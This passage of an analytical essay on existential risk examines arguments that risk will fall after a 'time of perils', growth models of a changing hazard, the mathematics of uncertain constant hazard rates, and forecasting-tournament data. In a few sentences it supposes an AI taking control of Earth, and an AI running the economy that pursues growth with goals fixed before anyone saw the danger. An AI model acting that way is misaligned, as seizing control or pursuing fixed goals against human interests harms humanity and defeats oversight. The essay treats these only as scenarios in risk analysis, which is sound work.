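**Dispersal in space.** Bostrom's second reason is that self-sustaining colonies on several planets, and eventually around several stars, would be hard to destroy all at once. Suppose each settlement independently has a 19% chance of dying out in a century. The chance of losing them all in the same century is 3.6% with two settlements and 0.7% with three. If humanity added one settlement per century and lost none until all died out together, the risks would have a finite sum and the long-run risk would be only about 23%.

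The calculation assumes that the risks to different settlements are independent. Thorstad grants that an asteroid is extremely unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only about 1 in 10,000, so removing it would hardly change his total of 1 in 6. Ord and many other pessimists think the larger dangers are engineered pandemics and AI with the wrong goals. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a machine that had taken control of Earth, and he suspects that people able to release a pathogen everywhere on Earth could also send it to nearby planets. If there is a 1% chance per century of a disaster that destroys every settlement, adding settlements never brings the total risk below 1%. Some writers also think that settling space would increase the risk, for instance by causing military conflict.

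Spreading to other stars might eventually reduce the risk. If nothing can travel faster than light, a catastrophe near one star could take years to reach the next, giving people there time to prepare. Thorstad accepts that this might protect humanity's very distant descendants, but objects that it would take many millennia. His objection is strong if dispersal has to end the dangerous period by itself. It is weaker if something else lowers the risk first, because dispersal could then keep the risk falling.

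**Running out of dangerous discoveries.** Bostrom's third reason is that, within the next several hundred years, humanity may develop many of the revolutionary technologies that are possible. If one of them was bound to cause an existential catastrophe, it would have done so by the end of that period. This argument concerns transition risk. A limited number of dangerous experiments has a limited total risk if none is certain to be fatal.

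In the same essay, Bostrom conjectures that if scientific and technological work continues, humanity will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that are possible, though he doesn't say this will happen within a few centuries. He also notes that people thought of many of the most serious existential risks only in recent decades, so others probably remain undiscovered.

Thorstad has no separate reply to the argument from exhaustion, but his general objection applies to it. People who think that current risk is high usually attribute it to new technology with unprecedented destructive power. Future technology is likely to be far more powerful, so the same reasoning seems to predict more danger. The argument and the objection could both be right if risk rises while discoveries continue and falls when they run out. But exhaustion removes only the risk of discovery itself, because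 a civilization that had invented everything would still have all its weapons.

### Will humanity become wiser?

Ord's main argument for a safer future is that humanity could become wiser. He thinks, as Sagan did, that humanity is in danger because its power has grown faster than its wisdom. As Thorstad describes the argument, Ord treats humanity as a single agent that is still very young. As it matures, it could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity, even if the average person doesn't become more virtuous. It would then choose to reduce the risk.

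Thorstad finds this short on details. He asks why these virtues should grow, and how they could reduce the risk both quickly and by a very large factor. He takes unity as an example. If a country with 5% of the world's population began to care about all of humanity instead of only its own people, it would care about twenty times as many people. The importance it gave to existential risk would rise at most twentyfold, which Thorstad considers far too little.

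The factor of twenty measures how much more such a country would care, not how much risk greater unity could remove. Two countries in an arms race may both want to stop but be unable to trust each other. If greater unity let them verify an agreement, they might end that danger without caring any more about humanity than before. But even if risk fell twentyfold, from 20% to 1% per century, the expected future would be only 99 centuries if the risk then stayed at 1%.

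Patience is harder to defend. Some countries have asked officials or citizens' assemblies to represent future generations, and Thorstad agrees that such institutions can help. But he doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are, especially if it demanded large sacrifices for people in the far future. Ord's argument therefore describes how risk could fall, but gives little evidence that it will fall soon.

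### What could keep risk high?

Those who expect risk to fall ask their critics what could cause a 10% risk of existential catastrophe in every century, forever. They argue that a civilization close to the limits of technology would know about all the major threats, could build systems to detect and stop them, and would no longer have to worry about surprising inventions.

The risk would stay at 10% only if there were a threat with no defence, or one whose defence is so expensive that nobody pays for it. Vacuum collapse might be a threat with no defence. In this hypothetical event, empty space shifts to a more stable state, and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. Nobody might pay for a defence that benefits every star system but costs more than any one of them can afford.

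This is a good reason to doubt a permanent risk of 10%, but a much smaller permanent risk would still make long survival unlikely. At 0.1% per century, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries and practically no chance of lasting a million. The defences could also fail or become dangerous. Bostrom describes a very stable political system that preserves itself through surveillance and population control, which could itself amount to an existential catastrophe.

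Humanity's past doesn't show whether today's level of risk will last, either. Natural risks have been low for a very long time, so if total risk is now around 19%, it must have risen a lot quite recently. We can view that rise as a temporary disturbance, like an illness, which suggests that risk will return to a low level, or as a rare change in humanity's circumstances, which suggests that the new level will persist until another rare change. Choosing between these views requires looking at the technologies involved.

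### The case for rising risk

If technology keeps making it easier to cause a global catastrophe, this century may be safer than the next. If the risk is 1% this century and doubles each century until it reaches 64% in the seventh, the cumulative risk is about 51% after six centuries and 82% after seven. A constant 1% risk would give less than 7% after seven centuries. A low estimate for this century therefore doesn't guarantee a low risk over the next thousand years.

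New safety technology may not solve the problem. Thorstad discusses asteroid deflection, which could prevent a natural catastrophe. Leading pessimists think developing it now would be a bad idea. Mining companies and armed forces would probably use the same technology, and these uses may be more likely to send an asteroid toward Earth than to keep one away. The example counts against the assumption that spending more on safety always reduces risk, although other safety measures, such as early detection of pandemics, don't have such an obvious dangerous use.

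Risk can't rise forever, because a probability can't exceed 100%, but it doesn't have to keep rising to threaten long-run survival. If it stops falling at any level above zero, even a low one, the sum of later risks has no limit. Long-run survival therefore depends less on how risk rose than on whether it then keeps falling.

### Growth models with a changing hazard

Economic models of growth try to explain why risk would rise and then fall. In the main model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, A is the level of technology, which also sets the highest possible consumption. Society consumes a share x of this maximum and gives up the rest to reduce risk, for example by banning a dangerous production method or paying for pandemic detection. Actual consumption is C = Ax, and the hazard rate is

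δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

where δ̄, α and β are constants. If x stays the same, better technology raises the hazard. Lowering x reduces it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so society can lower the hazard by keeping consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. Without this assumption, the only way to avoid catastrophe would be to let consumption fall to zero, which they regard as another way of destroying civilization.

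An imaginary planner chooses x at each moment to maximize expected well-being, giving less weight to later years. In a poor society, extra consumption is so valuable that the planner sets x at 1 and lets the risk grow along with technology. As the society grows richer, extra consumption adds less and there is more to lose, so the planner begins to sacrifice consumption for safety, and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

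Whether it falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is larger, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being can never rise above a certain ceiling. Once the planner has started to pay for safety, the best policy satisfies

C^(1−γ) = βδv

where v is the value of civilization's future. The left side is the benefit of raising consumption by a small percentage, and the right side is the expected loss from the extra risk.

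When γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as consumption grows, while v approaches a fixed value, so the hazard has to fall exponentially. When γ equals 1, the left side is constant and v grows in proportion to time, so the hazard falls only as 1/t. When γ is below 1, both the left side and v eventually grow at the same rate, and the hazard settles at a constant level.

| Value of γ | Hazard in the long run | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
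|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Falls exponentially | Above zero |
| Exactly 1 | Falls as 1/t | Zero |
| Below 1 | Approaches a positive constant | Zero |

The middle case resembles the future with a risk of 19%/n. In this case, even a planner who makes the best possible choices and makes the world steadily safer may not save humanity in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concentrate on values above 1, which they say match the evidence from several economic studies. But those studies measure how people value ordinary changes in consumption, and applying them to the survival of civilization is a large extrapolation.

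In their simulation, γ is 1.5, and the hazard rate is about 0.1% per year today, rises for about another 25 years, and then declines. The chance of surviving human-caused catastrophes from now on is about 65%, so the long-run risk is about 35%. A rough calculation from their parameters gives a risk of around 14% over the next hundred years, so more than half of the long-run risk comes after that.

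The 35% illustrates the model and isn't a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose today's hazard to match the Stern Review's 0.1%, which was itself a discounting assumption, and chose some other parameters to make the rise and fall easy to see. The result also depends on continued growth. If technology grew only as a power of time, tᵏ, instead of exponentially, k would have to exceed 5 under the same parameters. Otherwise, the planner's willingness to pay for safety would rise too slowly, and catastrophe would be certain.

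### How far to trust the downward slope

Thorstad says an earlier version of this model, by Aschenbrenner alone, is probably the best argument for the time of perils. But one of his two main objections to it was that consumption drove the risk, whereas most pessimists blame technologies such as AI and synthetic biology. In the later model, the hazard depends directly on the level of technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this version withstands Thorstad's criticism.

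Thorstad's other objection was that real societies don't choose the best policy. Safety from extinction benefits everyone, so each country would like the others to pay for it. Elections encourage politicians to seek quick results, and most of the people who would benefit from greater safety haven't been born. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or overturn their results, and cite researchers who argue that current policy is far from the best, even for people who care little about the distant future.

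They give an example in which faster progress is fatal. Suppose that the hazard is technology multiplied by a policy factor, and that the policy factor falls as 1/(1 + t)² however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the area under the hazard curve is finite and humanity may survive. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the policy factor falls too slowly to keep up, so the area is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

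Some evidence suggests that societies give up more for safety as they become richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this figure greatly understates the sacrifice, because it leaves out the cost of regulation. They also cite historical work suggesting that three centuries ago people hardly had the idea of a human-caused existential catastrophe. Still, an increase from almost nothing doesn't show that spending will grow as quickly as the model requires.

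Growiec and Prettner examine a world in which the correction never comes. An AI runs the economy, and its goals became fixed before anyone realized that rising consumption increases the danger. It therefore continues to pursue growth without paying for safety. In one version, the annual hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption:

m(t) = ε log C(t)

Here ε is the strength of the link between consumption and risk. If consumption starts at 1 and grows exponentially at a rate g, its logarithm is gt, so the hazard increases by the same amount every year. The probability of surviving to time t is then e^(−εgt²/2), and humanity's expected lifespan after the AI takes over is √(π/(2εg)), which is shorter when growth is faster.

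Trammell and Aschenbrenner also try a version in which the hazard can't rise above a fixed maximum. Extinction is still certain, because the hazard never falls to zero. With a discount rate of 3%, consumption growth of 30% per year and a value of 1.5 for their parameter γ, the planner would accept such an economy only if the maximum hazard were below about 0.009% per year. That is about 0.9% per century, and it would give humanity a roughly even chance of lasting 7,900 years. The planner can accept certain extinction because the discount rate gives almost no weight to people that far in the future.

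The two papers disagree about the long run mainly because they assume different things about whether anyone responds to the danger. In the version with a steadily rising hazard, if ε is 0.0001 and growth is 30% per year, the cumulative risk is about 14% in the first century after the takeover, close to the next-century risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. It reaches 45% after two centuries and 74% after three, and continues toward 100%, whereas in their simulation it never rises above about 35%.

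## If the level of risk is unknown

If people don't know how dangerous the world is today, the risk they expect in later centuries can fall even if the world becomes no safer.

Suppose a person believes that every century carries the same risk, but doesn't know whether it is 1% or 37% and thinks the two equally likely. This person should put the risk in the first century at 19%, the average of the two. A second person, who is certain that the rate is 19%, gives the same answer. A survey about this century can't tell them apart, yet they disagree sharply about the next thousand years. The first person's probability of surviving ten centuries is

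S(10) = ½ × 0.99¹⁰ + ½ × 0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.457

so the cumulative risk is about 54%. For the second person it is 88%.

The first person's state of mind is probably more common. Someone might think that engineered pandemics will be either fairly easy or almost impossible to contain, and have no idea which. Ord also says that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which suggests that each one summarizes a range of possible rates.

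### Why uncertainty raises the chance of survival

If r is the same in every century but unknown, then

E[(1 − r)ⁿ] ≥ (1 − E[r])ⁿ

where E means the average over the possible values of r, weighted by how probable the person thinks each one is. The left side is the person's probability of surviving n centuries. The right side is the result of treating the average rate as if it were known.

For two centuries, the left side exceeds the right by the variance of r, a measure of its spread. Both possible rates in the example are 18 percentage points from the average, so the variance is 0.18², or 0.0324. The chance of surviving two centuries is therefore 0.6561 + 0.0324 = 0.6885.

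For longer periods, the inequality follows from the shape of (1 − r)ⁿ. As r increases, the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so it never dips below a straight line that just touches it. The line that touches it at the average rate has an average height of (1 − E[r])ⁿ over the possible rates, because deviations above and below the average cancel out. The average height of the curve is therefore at least as great. The two sides are equal only if n is 1 or the person is certain of the rate.

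In the example, a rate of 37% makes survival for ten centuries almost impossible, but the probability can't go below zero. A rate of 1% leaves a 90% chance of surviving that long. The low rate therefore raises the average chance of survival more than the high rate lowers it.

So 88% is the highest ten-century risk consistent with a first-century estimate of 19% and a constant but unknown rate. The lowest is 19%, which results from giving 19% credence (degree of belief) to a rate of 100% and 81% credence to a rate of zero. In that case, the catastrophe either happens this century or never.

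### Survival as evidence

Surviving a century is evidence that the rate was low. By Bayes' rule, a person who began with equal credence in 1% and 37% should afterwards give the lower rate a credence of 0.5 × 0.99 / 0.81, or 61%. The expected risk in the second century is then 15%. Further safe centuries lower it more:

| Centuries survived | Credence in the 1% rate | Expected risk in the next century | Cumulative risk, seen from today | The same, if the rate is known to be 19% |
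|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 61% | 15.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 71% | 11.4% | 31.2% | 34.4% |
| 5 | 91% | 4.4% | 47.5% | 65.1% |
| 10 | 99% | 1.4% | 54.3% | 87.8% |

The true rate never changes. People who live ten centuries from now just have better evidence that it was low all along. Somebody making an estimate today doesn't have to wait for that evidence, because the rate is low in most of the futures in which humanity survives that long.

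*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a forum essay, applies this reasoning to a common calculation. For example, Marginal Revolution's *What is the Probability of a Nuclear War?* (2019) takes an annual probability of 1.17% and concludes that a child born that year has a nearly 60% chance of seeing a nuclear war in a 75-year life. The arithmetic is correct if 1.17% is a known rate, like the chance of heads on a coin of known bias. But the calculation assumes that the estimate stays the same however long peace lasts, and someone who gives nuclear war a 1% chance per year today might well give it less after 50 years without one.

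The essay compares two models that both start with a 5% annual risk of nuclear war. If the rate is fixed, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for a century is 0.6%. If the rate is revised after each peaceful year, the chance is 17%. The 5% is deliberately high, to make the difference easy to see. With more realistic inputs, the risk of nuclear war over a century is 76% with a fixed rate and 57% with a revised one.

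A simple learning model, in which the annual risk is 1/(20 + n) after n peaceful years, gives almost the same result as the essay's. The risk starts at 5% and falls to 1.7% after 40 years, and the chance of getting through a century is 19/119, or 16%.

How much people should learn from survival depends on what they knew before. In the comments, the essay's author says that the fixed-rate formula works fairly well for a 100-year forecast if the forecaster has much more than 100 years of data. Forecasters often have that much data on natural hazards, but not on nuclear weapons. Another commenter points out that most of Ord's 1 in 6 estimate comes from AI, where the danger lies in a single transition. So surviving a century in which nobody built superhuman AI is little evidence that building it would be safe.

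Uncertainty also affects conversions from long periods to short ones. Converting the 54% over ten centuries into a constant rate gives 7.5% per century, but the person who holds that belief puts the risk in the first century at 19%. Leslie's 30% over five centuries converts to 6.9% per century, which may likewise be too low for the first century.

This effect occurs only if the rate persists from century to century. Suppose instead that each century's risk is independently either 1% or 37%, with equal probability. Surviving the first century then gives no evidence about the risk in the second, and the ten-century risk is 88% again. Real uncertainty is probably partly about lasting facts, such as how hard it is to defend against pathogens, and partly about temporary ones, such as who governs the major powers.

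### A continuous spread of rates

Few people believe that only two rates are possible. In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) used a continuous range of rates to explain why people and animals discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gently. If a reward might disappear during the wait, its value should fall in line with the probability that it is still available. A constant hazard rate gives an exponential curve if the rate is known, but uncertainty about the rate gives a curve that matches the observed behaviour.

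Let λ be the constant hazard rate per century. Sozou's spread gives it the probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), so the average hazard is k and low hazards are more probable than high ones. For each λ, the probability of surviving t centuries is e^(−λt). Averaging over all the possible hazards gives

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

If the risk in the first century is 19%, then 1/(1 + k) = 0.81 and k is about 0.235. The probability of surviving ten centuries is then 1/3.35, or 30%, and the cumulative risk is 70%. The expected hazard after surviving t centuries is k/(1 + kt), which falls from 0.235 per century today to 0.070 after ten centuries.

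Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, illustrates the intuition with a promise of money. If the promise is still good after 80 months, the person who made it is probably reliable, so it is likely to still be good after 100 months.

Sozou's spread is one member of a larger family, the gamma distributions. For these, Schultheis and colleagues derive

S(t) = 1/(1 + t/β)^α

where α controls how tightly the belief clusters around its average and β sets the scale. Sozou's case is α = 1, with β = 1/k. With α = 4, the standard deviation of the hazard is half its average, and a first-century risk of 19% leads to a ten-century risk of 82%. As α grows, the result approaches the 88% for a known rate.

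Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, uses a uniform spread, in which every hazard between zero and some maximum K is equally likely. Survival is then (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt), which is soon very close to 1/(Kt). From that point on, each doubling of the time halves the chance of survival. Here are the results of these different beliefs, all of which give 19% for the first century:

| Belief about the constant rate | Risk after 10 centuries | Risk after 100 |
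|---|---|---|
| Known for certain | 87.8% | over 99.999% |
| Gamma distribution with α = 4 | 82.3% | 99.9% |
| Uniform between zero and a maximum | 77.4% | 97.7% |
| Exponential (Sozou) | 70.1% | 95.9% |
| Equal credence in 1% and 37% | 54.3% | 81.7% |

The century estimate fits all of these rows equally well. To choose between them, we would have to ask respondents how sure they are of the rate.

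### The Lindy effect and the lowest rate

Ord's paper is about the "Lindy effect", the tendency of some things to last longer the longer they have already lasted. For example, a book that has been in print for 300 years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. Ord shows that an unknown constant hazard is enough to produce this effect, although people often explain it by saying that such things grow more robust with age. If we watch a radioactive isotope of unknown half-life and it doesn't decay, we have reason to think that it was stable from the start, even though it hasn't become more stable while we watched.

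He extends the result to hazards that rise over time. If the hazard is an unknown multiple of some power of time, such as t or t², a long past still implies a longer expected future, because the evidence of robustness outweighs the real deterioration. The effect disappears when the hazard grows exponentially. People could therefore reasonably become more optimistic about existential risk with each safe century, even if the world were slowly becoming more dangerous.

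Ord traces the idea to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown share of black ones, where every share is equally likely beforehand. After n white balls in a row, the probability that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). If we treat the 81 years since 1945 as 81 white balls, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 83 chance of extinction next year and a 55% chance within a century. Hardly anyone would accept these figures. They are so high because the rule starts from the assumption that an annual risk of 90% is as plausible as one of 0.1%, and 81 years of survival can't fully correct that.

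The same mathematics appears in economics. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considered a planner who doesn't know the right interest rate for comparing present costs with distant benefits. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future*, illustrate his result with three equally likely rates of 1%, 2% and 3% per year. The planner averages the discount factors, which are the present values of a future dollar under each rate. The combined rate starts at 2% and falls as the high-rate cases contribute less and less to the average. After a century it is about 1.4%, and it keeps falling toward 1%.

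The lowest rate a person considers possible therefore eventually determines the shape of the survival curve. In the example with 1% and 37%, the expected risk falls and levels off at 1% per century. Ord likewise notes that if a person is sure the hazard exceeds some minimum, however small, the Lindy effect fades and the probability of survival eventually falls exponentially.

Weitzman's result caused a long dispute, because the economist Christian Gollier found that averaging future values instead of present ones reverses it. This problem doesn't arise for survival, because the probability of surviving to a given date is the average of the probabilities under each possible rate. But the result for survival also requires persistence, a condition that *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) states explicitly for interest rates. In practice, Britain and France use discount rates that decline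 with time, according to *Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, 2014).

### Surviving without limit

If the constant rate is known, the chance of surviving forever is 0 for any positive rate and 1 for a rate of zero. When a person is unsure of the rate, averaging these cases gives

lim S(n) = P(r = 0) as n → ∞

If the rate is constant but unknown, the probability of lasting survival equals the credence that the rate is zero. How someone divides the remaining credence among positive rates doesn't change this probability, although it affects how long humanity can expect to last.

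If we change the first example slightly, to equal credence in 0% and 38%, the first-century risk is still 19%. The ten-century risk falls from 54% to just under 50%. But the long-run risk falls from 100% to 50%, because the lower rate is now 0% instead of 1%. Whether the lower rate is zero or just very small therefore has little effect on the risk over the first thousand years, but a large effect on the long-run risk.

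None of the smooth spreads in the table allows for lasting survival, because they all include rates arbitrarily close to zero but give zero no probability. In Sozou's case, humanity's expected lifespan is infinite even though catastrophe is certain, because the very low rates make extremely long futures just probable enough to raise the average without limit. Ord warns that averages like this depend on durations far beyond any data, and that some unforeseen process could cut those durations short.

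Ord's own two estimates also fit a constant but unknown rate of risk. Equal credence in 0 and 1/3 per century gives a 1 in 6 risk in the first century and 1 in 2 overall. In *The Precipice*, he instead expects the risk itself to fall. Both accounts give the same two estimates, so you can't tell from the estimates alone which one a person believes.

### A reply to permanent risk

A 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the discount rate for future lives is not zero, because there will always be some risk that future people never exist. Its author expects today's threats to linger, technology to produce new ones, and dangerous tools to become easier to obtain. The post assumes that the risk falls over the next two centuries and then stays at about 1 in 10,000 per year. On these assumptions humanity can expect to last about another 8,200 years, although the author calls the risk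 estimates weak.

Shulman (2022), in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, replied that if civilization survives, the rate will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries. His reasons include cheap detection of pathogens, settlements in space, and AI systems that enforce treaties between states for as long as necessary. He thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching such a stable condition. Anyone defending a lifespan of only thousands of years would have to be more than 99% confident that humanity won't reach it. He cites Weitzman's paper for the general point that the possibilities with high rates drop out early and leave the low ones.

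Another commenter suggested that badly designed or misused AI might still pose a risk of 1–5% per century. Shulman answered that such an AI would be hopelessly outnumbered by trustworthy ones, and he put the remaining risk at around 1 in a million per century. At that rate, humanity would last another 100 million years on average. A 50% credence in the stable state would then add 50 million years to the expected lifespan, about 6,000 times the post's estimate of 8,200 years. A credence of 1 in 10,000 would add 10,000 years, which is still more than the post's estimate.

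Even a tiny credence in the stable state can account for most of the expected length of the future, but it takes a moderate credence to make long survival likely. A person with a credence of 1 in 10,000 should give the future a much longer expected length, but should still put the risk over the next million years at about 99.99%. With a credence of 50%, that risk is about 50%.

Shulman mentions one gap in his argument. If we live in a computer simulation, whoever runs it could shut it down, however safe the world inside is. Another commenter replied that it matters whether we are certain of this risk or only suspect it. Someone who is certain of a small constant risk of shutdown has to put the long-run chance of survival at close to zero, while someone who is 90% sure that there is no such risk has to lower their estimate by at most a tenth.

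The main weakness of Shulman's reply is that nobody has measured the credence in a stable state. We have never observed a civilization reach one, and humanity's own survival can't settle the matter in any useful time. If the risk is either zero or 0.1% per century, a thousand safe years raise the odds in favour of zero by only 1%, and doubling those odds takes about 700 safe centuries. The credence has to come from arguments about technology and politics, which are open to the same doubts as the arguments for a time of perils.

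The same objection applies to the post, since no one has measured a permanent rate of 1 in 10,000 either, and the post's conclusion requires far more confidence. Shulman's reply is a good reason not to be nearly certain of eventual catastrophe, but a much weaker reason to settle on 50%.

### Extrapolating from a group

Anchugina and colleagues note that the average that describes one uncertain person can also describe a planner acting for many people with different discount rates. We can treat survey respondents' answers the same way, as competing views about the risk.

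Take the five invented respondents who gave 2%, 5%, 19%, 30% and 50% for the period to 2100, and suppose that each of them expects the same risk in each of ten such periods. Their cumulative risks are about 18%, 40%, 88%, 97% and 99.9%. There are at least three ways to report a group result:

| Method | Ten-period risk |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate the median answer, 19% | 87.8% |
| Extrapolate the mean answer, 21.2% | 90.8% |
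| Extrapolate each answer, then take the mean | 68.7% |

The median is a fair description of the middle respondent, who stays in the middle at every horizon because extrapolation keeps people in the same order. But a reader who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should use the third method. The two optimists give humanity a good chance of surviving all ten periods, and the first two methods lose that information. Even 68.7% may be too high, because it treats each respondent as certain of their own rate.

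Real disagreement is far wider than in this example. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analysed 157 estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 from the 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, known as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. He converted each estimate into a constant annual rate and left out answers of exactly zero. The rate at the 95th percentile was about 68,000 times the rate at the 5th. Extending his figures to a thousand years gives:

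| Rate used | Annual risk | Risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.0000127% | 0.01% |
| Geometric mean | 0.0136% | 13% |
| Median | 0.0287% | 25% |
| Mean | 0.165% | 81% |
| 95th percentile | 0.857% | 99.98% |

Grilo observes that a forecaster's optimism matters much more than the choice among common methods for combining forecasts. The highest combined rate is only 12 times the lowest, but over a thousand years the lowest implies a risk of 13% and the highest a risk of 81%.

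The 81% is too high as an average of the forecasters' views. Half of those who gave a nonzero answer have rates at or below the median, and those rates imply a risk of at most 25% over a thousand years. Even if the other half were certain of extinction, the average risk would be only about 62%. Over a million years, the median rate leaves practically no chance of survival. The most optimistic twentieth of the forecasters would still give at least an 88% chance, which by itself keeps the average above 4%. As in Weitzman's result, the lowest rates determine the average chance of survival in the long run.

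This gives great influence to the smallest answers, which are also the hardest to interpret. The lowest nonzero estimate corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 100 billion by 2100. Five of the 157 forecasters answered exactly zero, and all five were superforecasters. Grilo considers zero unreasonable, because nobody can be infinitely confident that humans won't go extinct, and supposes that these forecasters meant an astronomically low risk.

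Suppose every forecaster's rate lasts forever. If we include the five zeros and take them literally, the average long-run risk is 152/157, or 96.8%, and the other 3.2% comes entirely from five people who may only have been rounding. If we leave them out, the average is 100%. A forecaster who literally means zero is certain that there is no risk before 2100, which is a much stronger position than a 50% credence that the rate is zero. Even that forecaster may expect considerable risk after 2100, which the question didn't cover.

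## What people say when asked about several horizons

A second deadline removes part of this ambiguity. Suppose a person gives the probabilities F(a) and F(b) for catastrophe by an earlier date a and a later date b. The risk they expect between the two dates, given survival to the first, is

(F(b) − F(a))/(1 − F(a))

This is the earlier formula for the later risk q, with a fixed date instead of an unlimited future. Someone who gives 19% for 2100 and 20% for 2200 expects a risk of about 1% in the 22nd century. If they give 34% for 2200, they expect the risk to stay about the same, and if they give 60%, they expect it to rise to about 51%.

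Survey deadlines are rarely evenly spaced, so it helps to convert the risk between two dates into an annual rate:

1 − [(1 − F(b))/(1 − F(a))]^(1/(b − a))

The result is an average over the interval, so it can't show whether the person expects the danger to be spread evenly or to come in a single year.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament that supplied Grilo's 157 estimates is the largest study in which the same people gave extinction forecasts for several dates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes the stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters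 or only of experts, and later in mixed teams. Finally, they saw the forecasts and arguments of other teams. They could revise their forecasts after each stage.

For dates after 2030, the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would answer, because it could not wait until 2100 to find out whose forecasts were best.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave human extinction a 6% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. Spread evenly over the period, these are annual risks of about 0.08% and 0.013%. The organizers counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction, so the estimates include outcomes in which a few thousand people survive.

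Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, also gives medians for the earlier dates. The last three columns below convert them into annual rates. Forecasts closed at the end of October 2022, so the first interval is a little over eight years.

| Extinction forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Annual risk to 2030 | Annual risk, 2031–2050 | Annual risk, 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
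| All causes, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.0012% | 0.0145% | 0.0141% |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.0024% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0013% |
| Natural causes, superforecasters | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% | 0.00005% | 0.00005% | 0.00006% |

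The row for natural causes is reassuring. Asteroids and volcanoes should threaten humanity at a nearly constant rate, and the superforecasters' medians imply such a rate, about 1 in 2 million per year. This is also below the tightest upper bound from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, 1 in 870,000 per year.

For AI, the superforecasters' annual risk is more than 500 times higher after 2050 than before 2030. A constant rate can't explain this, even if people are unsure what the rate is, because the average annual risk they expect could then fall as the horizon gets longer but not rise. The same is true of the group's median if the same people answer for every date. The superforecasters' average annual risk from now to 2100 is about 400 times their average to 2030, so at least some of them must expect the danger from AI to grow.

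The AI experts' rate peaks between 2031 and 2050 and then falls by more than a quarter. This might be a weak sign of a time of perils. Only 29 experts answered, and the fall would have disappeared if their median for 2100 had been 3.8% instead of 3%.

The superforecasters' total rate of risk from all causes jumps after 2030 and then stays flat, but their estimates of the risk from AI and from nuclear weapons both keep rising after 2050. For the total to stay flat, the risk from everything else would have to shrink, and it is hard to see why it would. More likely, the medians for the separate causes are inconsistent with the median for the total, as in the Oxford survey. The flat rate may not describe what any individual forecaster believes.

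Participants also estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. For AI, the superforecasters' medians were 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. The implied annual rate falls from 0.036% between 2030 and 2050 to 0.028% between 2050 and 2100, while the rate for extinction rises almost fivefold. So the superforecasters seem to expect AI disasters to become slightly rarer but far more lethal. Perhaps they think killing everyone requires much more advanced systems than killing hundreds of millions.

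The risk can follow a similar pattern over time even when its level is very different. Hadshar also reports medians for the 20% of AI experts who best predicted other people's answers. This subgroup's median probability of extinction from AI is 0.0003% by 2030, 0.08% by 2050 and 0.24% by 2100. Its annual rates after 2030 are 12 to 14 times lower than those of the AI experts as a whole, but they are also highest between 2030 and 2050 and then fall by about a fifth. The subgroup has only five people, so the similarity could be due to chance.

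### How far to trust the shape

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people more freely look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon.

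If this is right, some of the rise in the annual rates may come from the way people forecast. Someone who gives a high probability for 2030 risks embarrassment within a few years, which isn't a risk with a high probability for 2100. The implied annual rate between the two dates will therefore be higher even if the person has no particular reason to expect more danger then.

Selection may also matter. Commenters on the institute's announcement note that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also note that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

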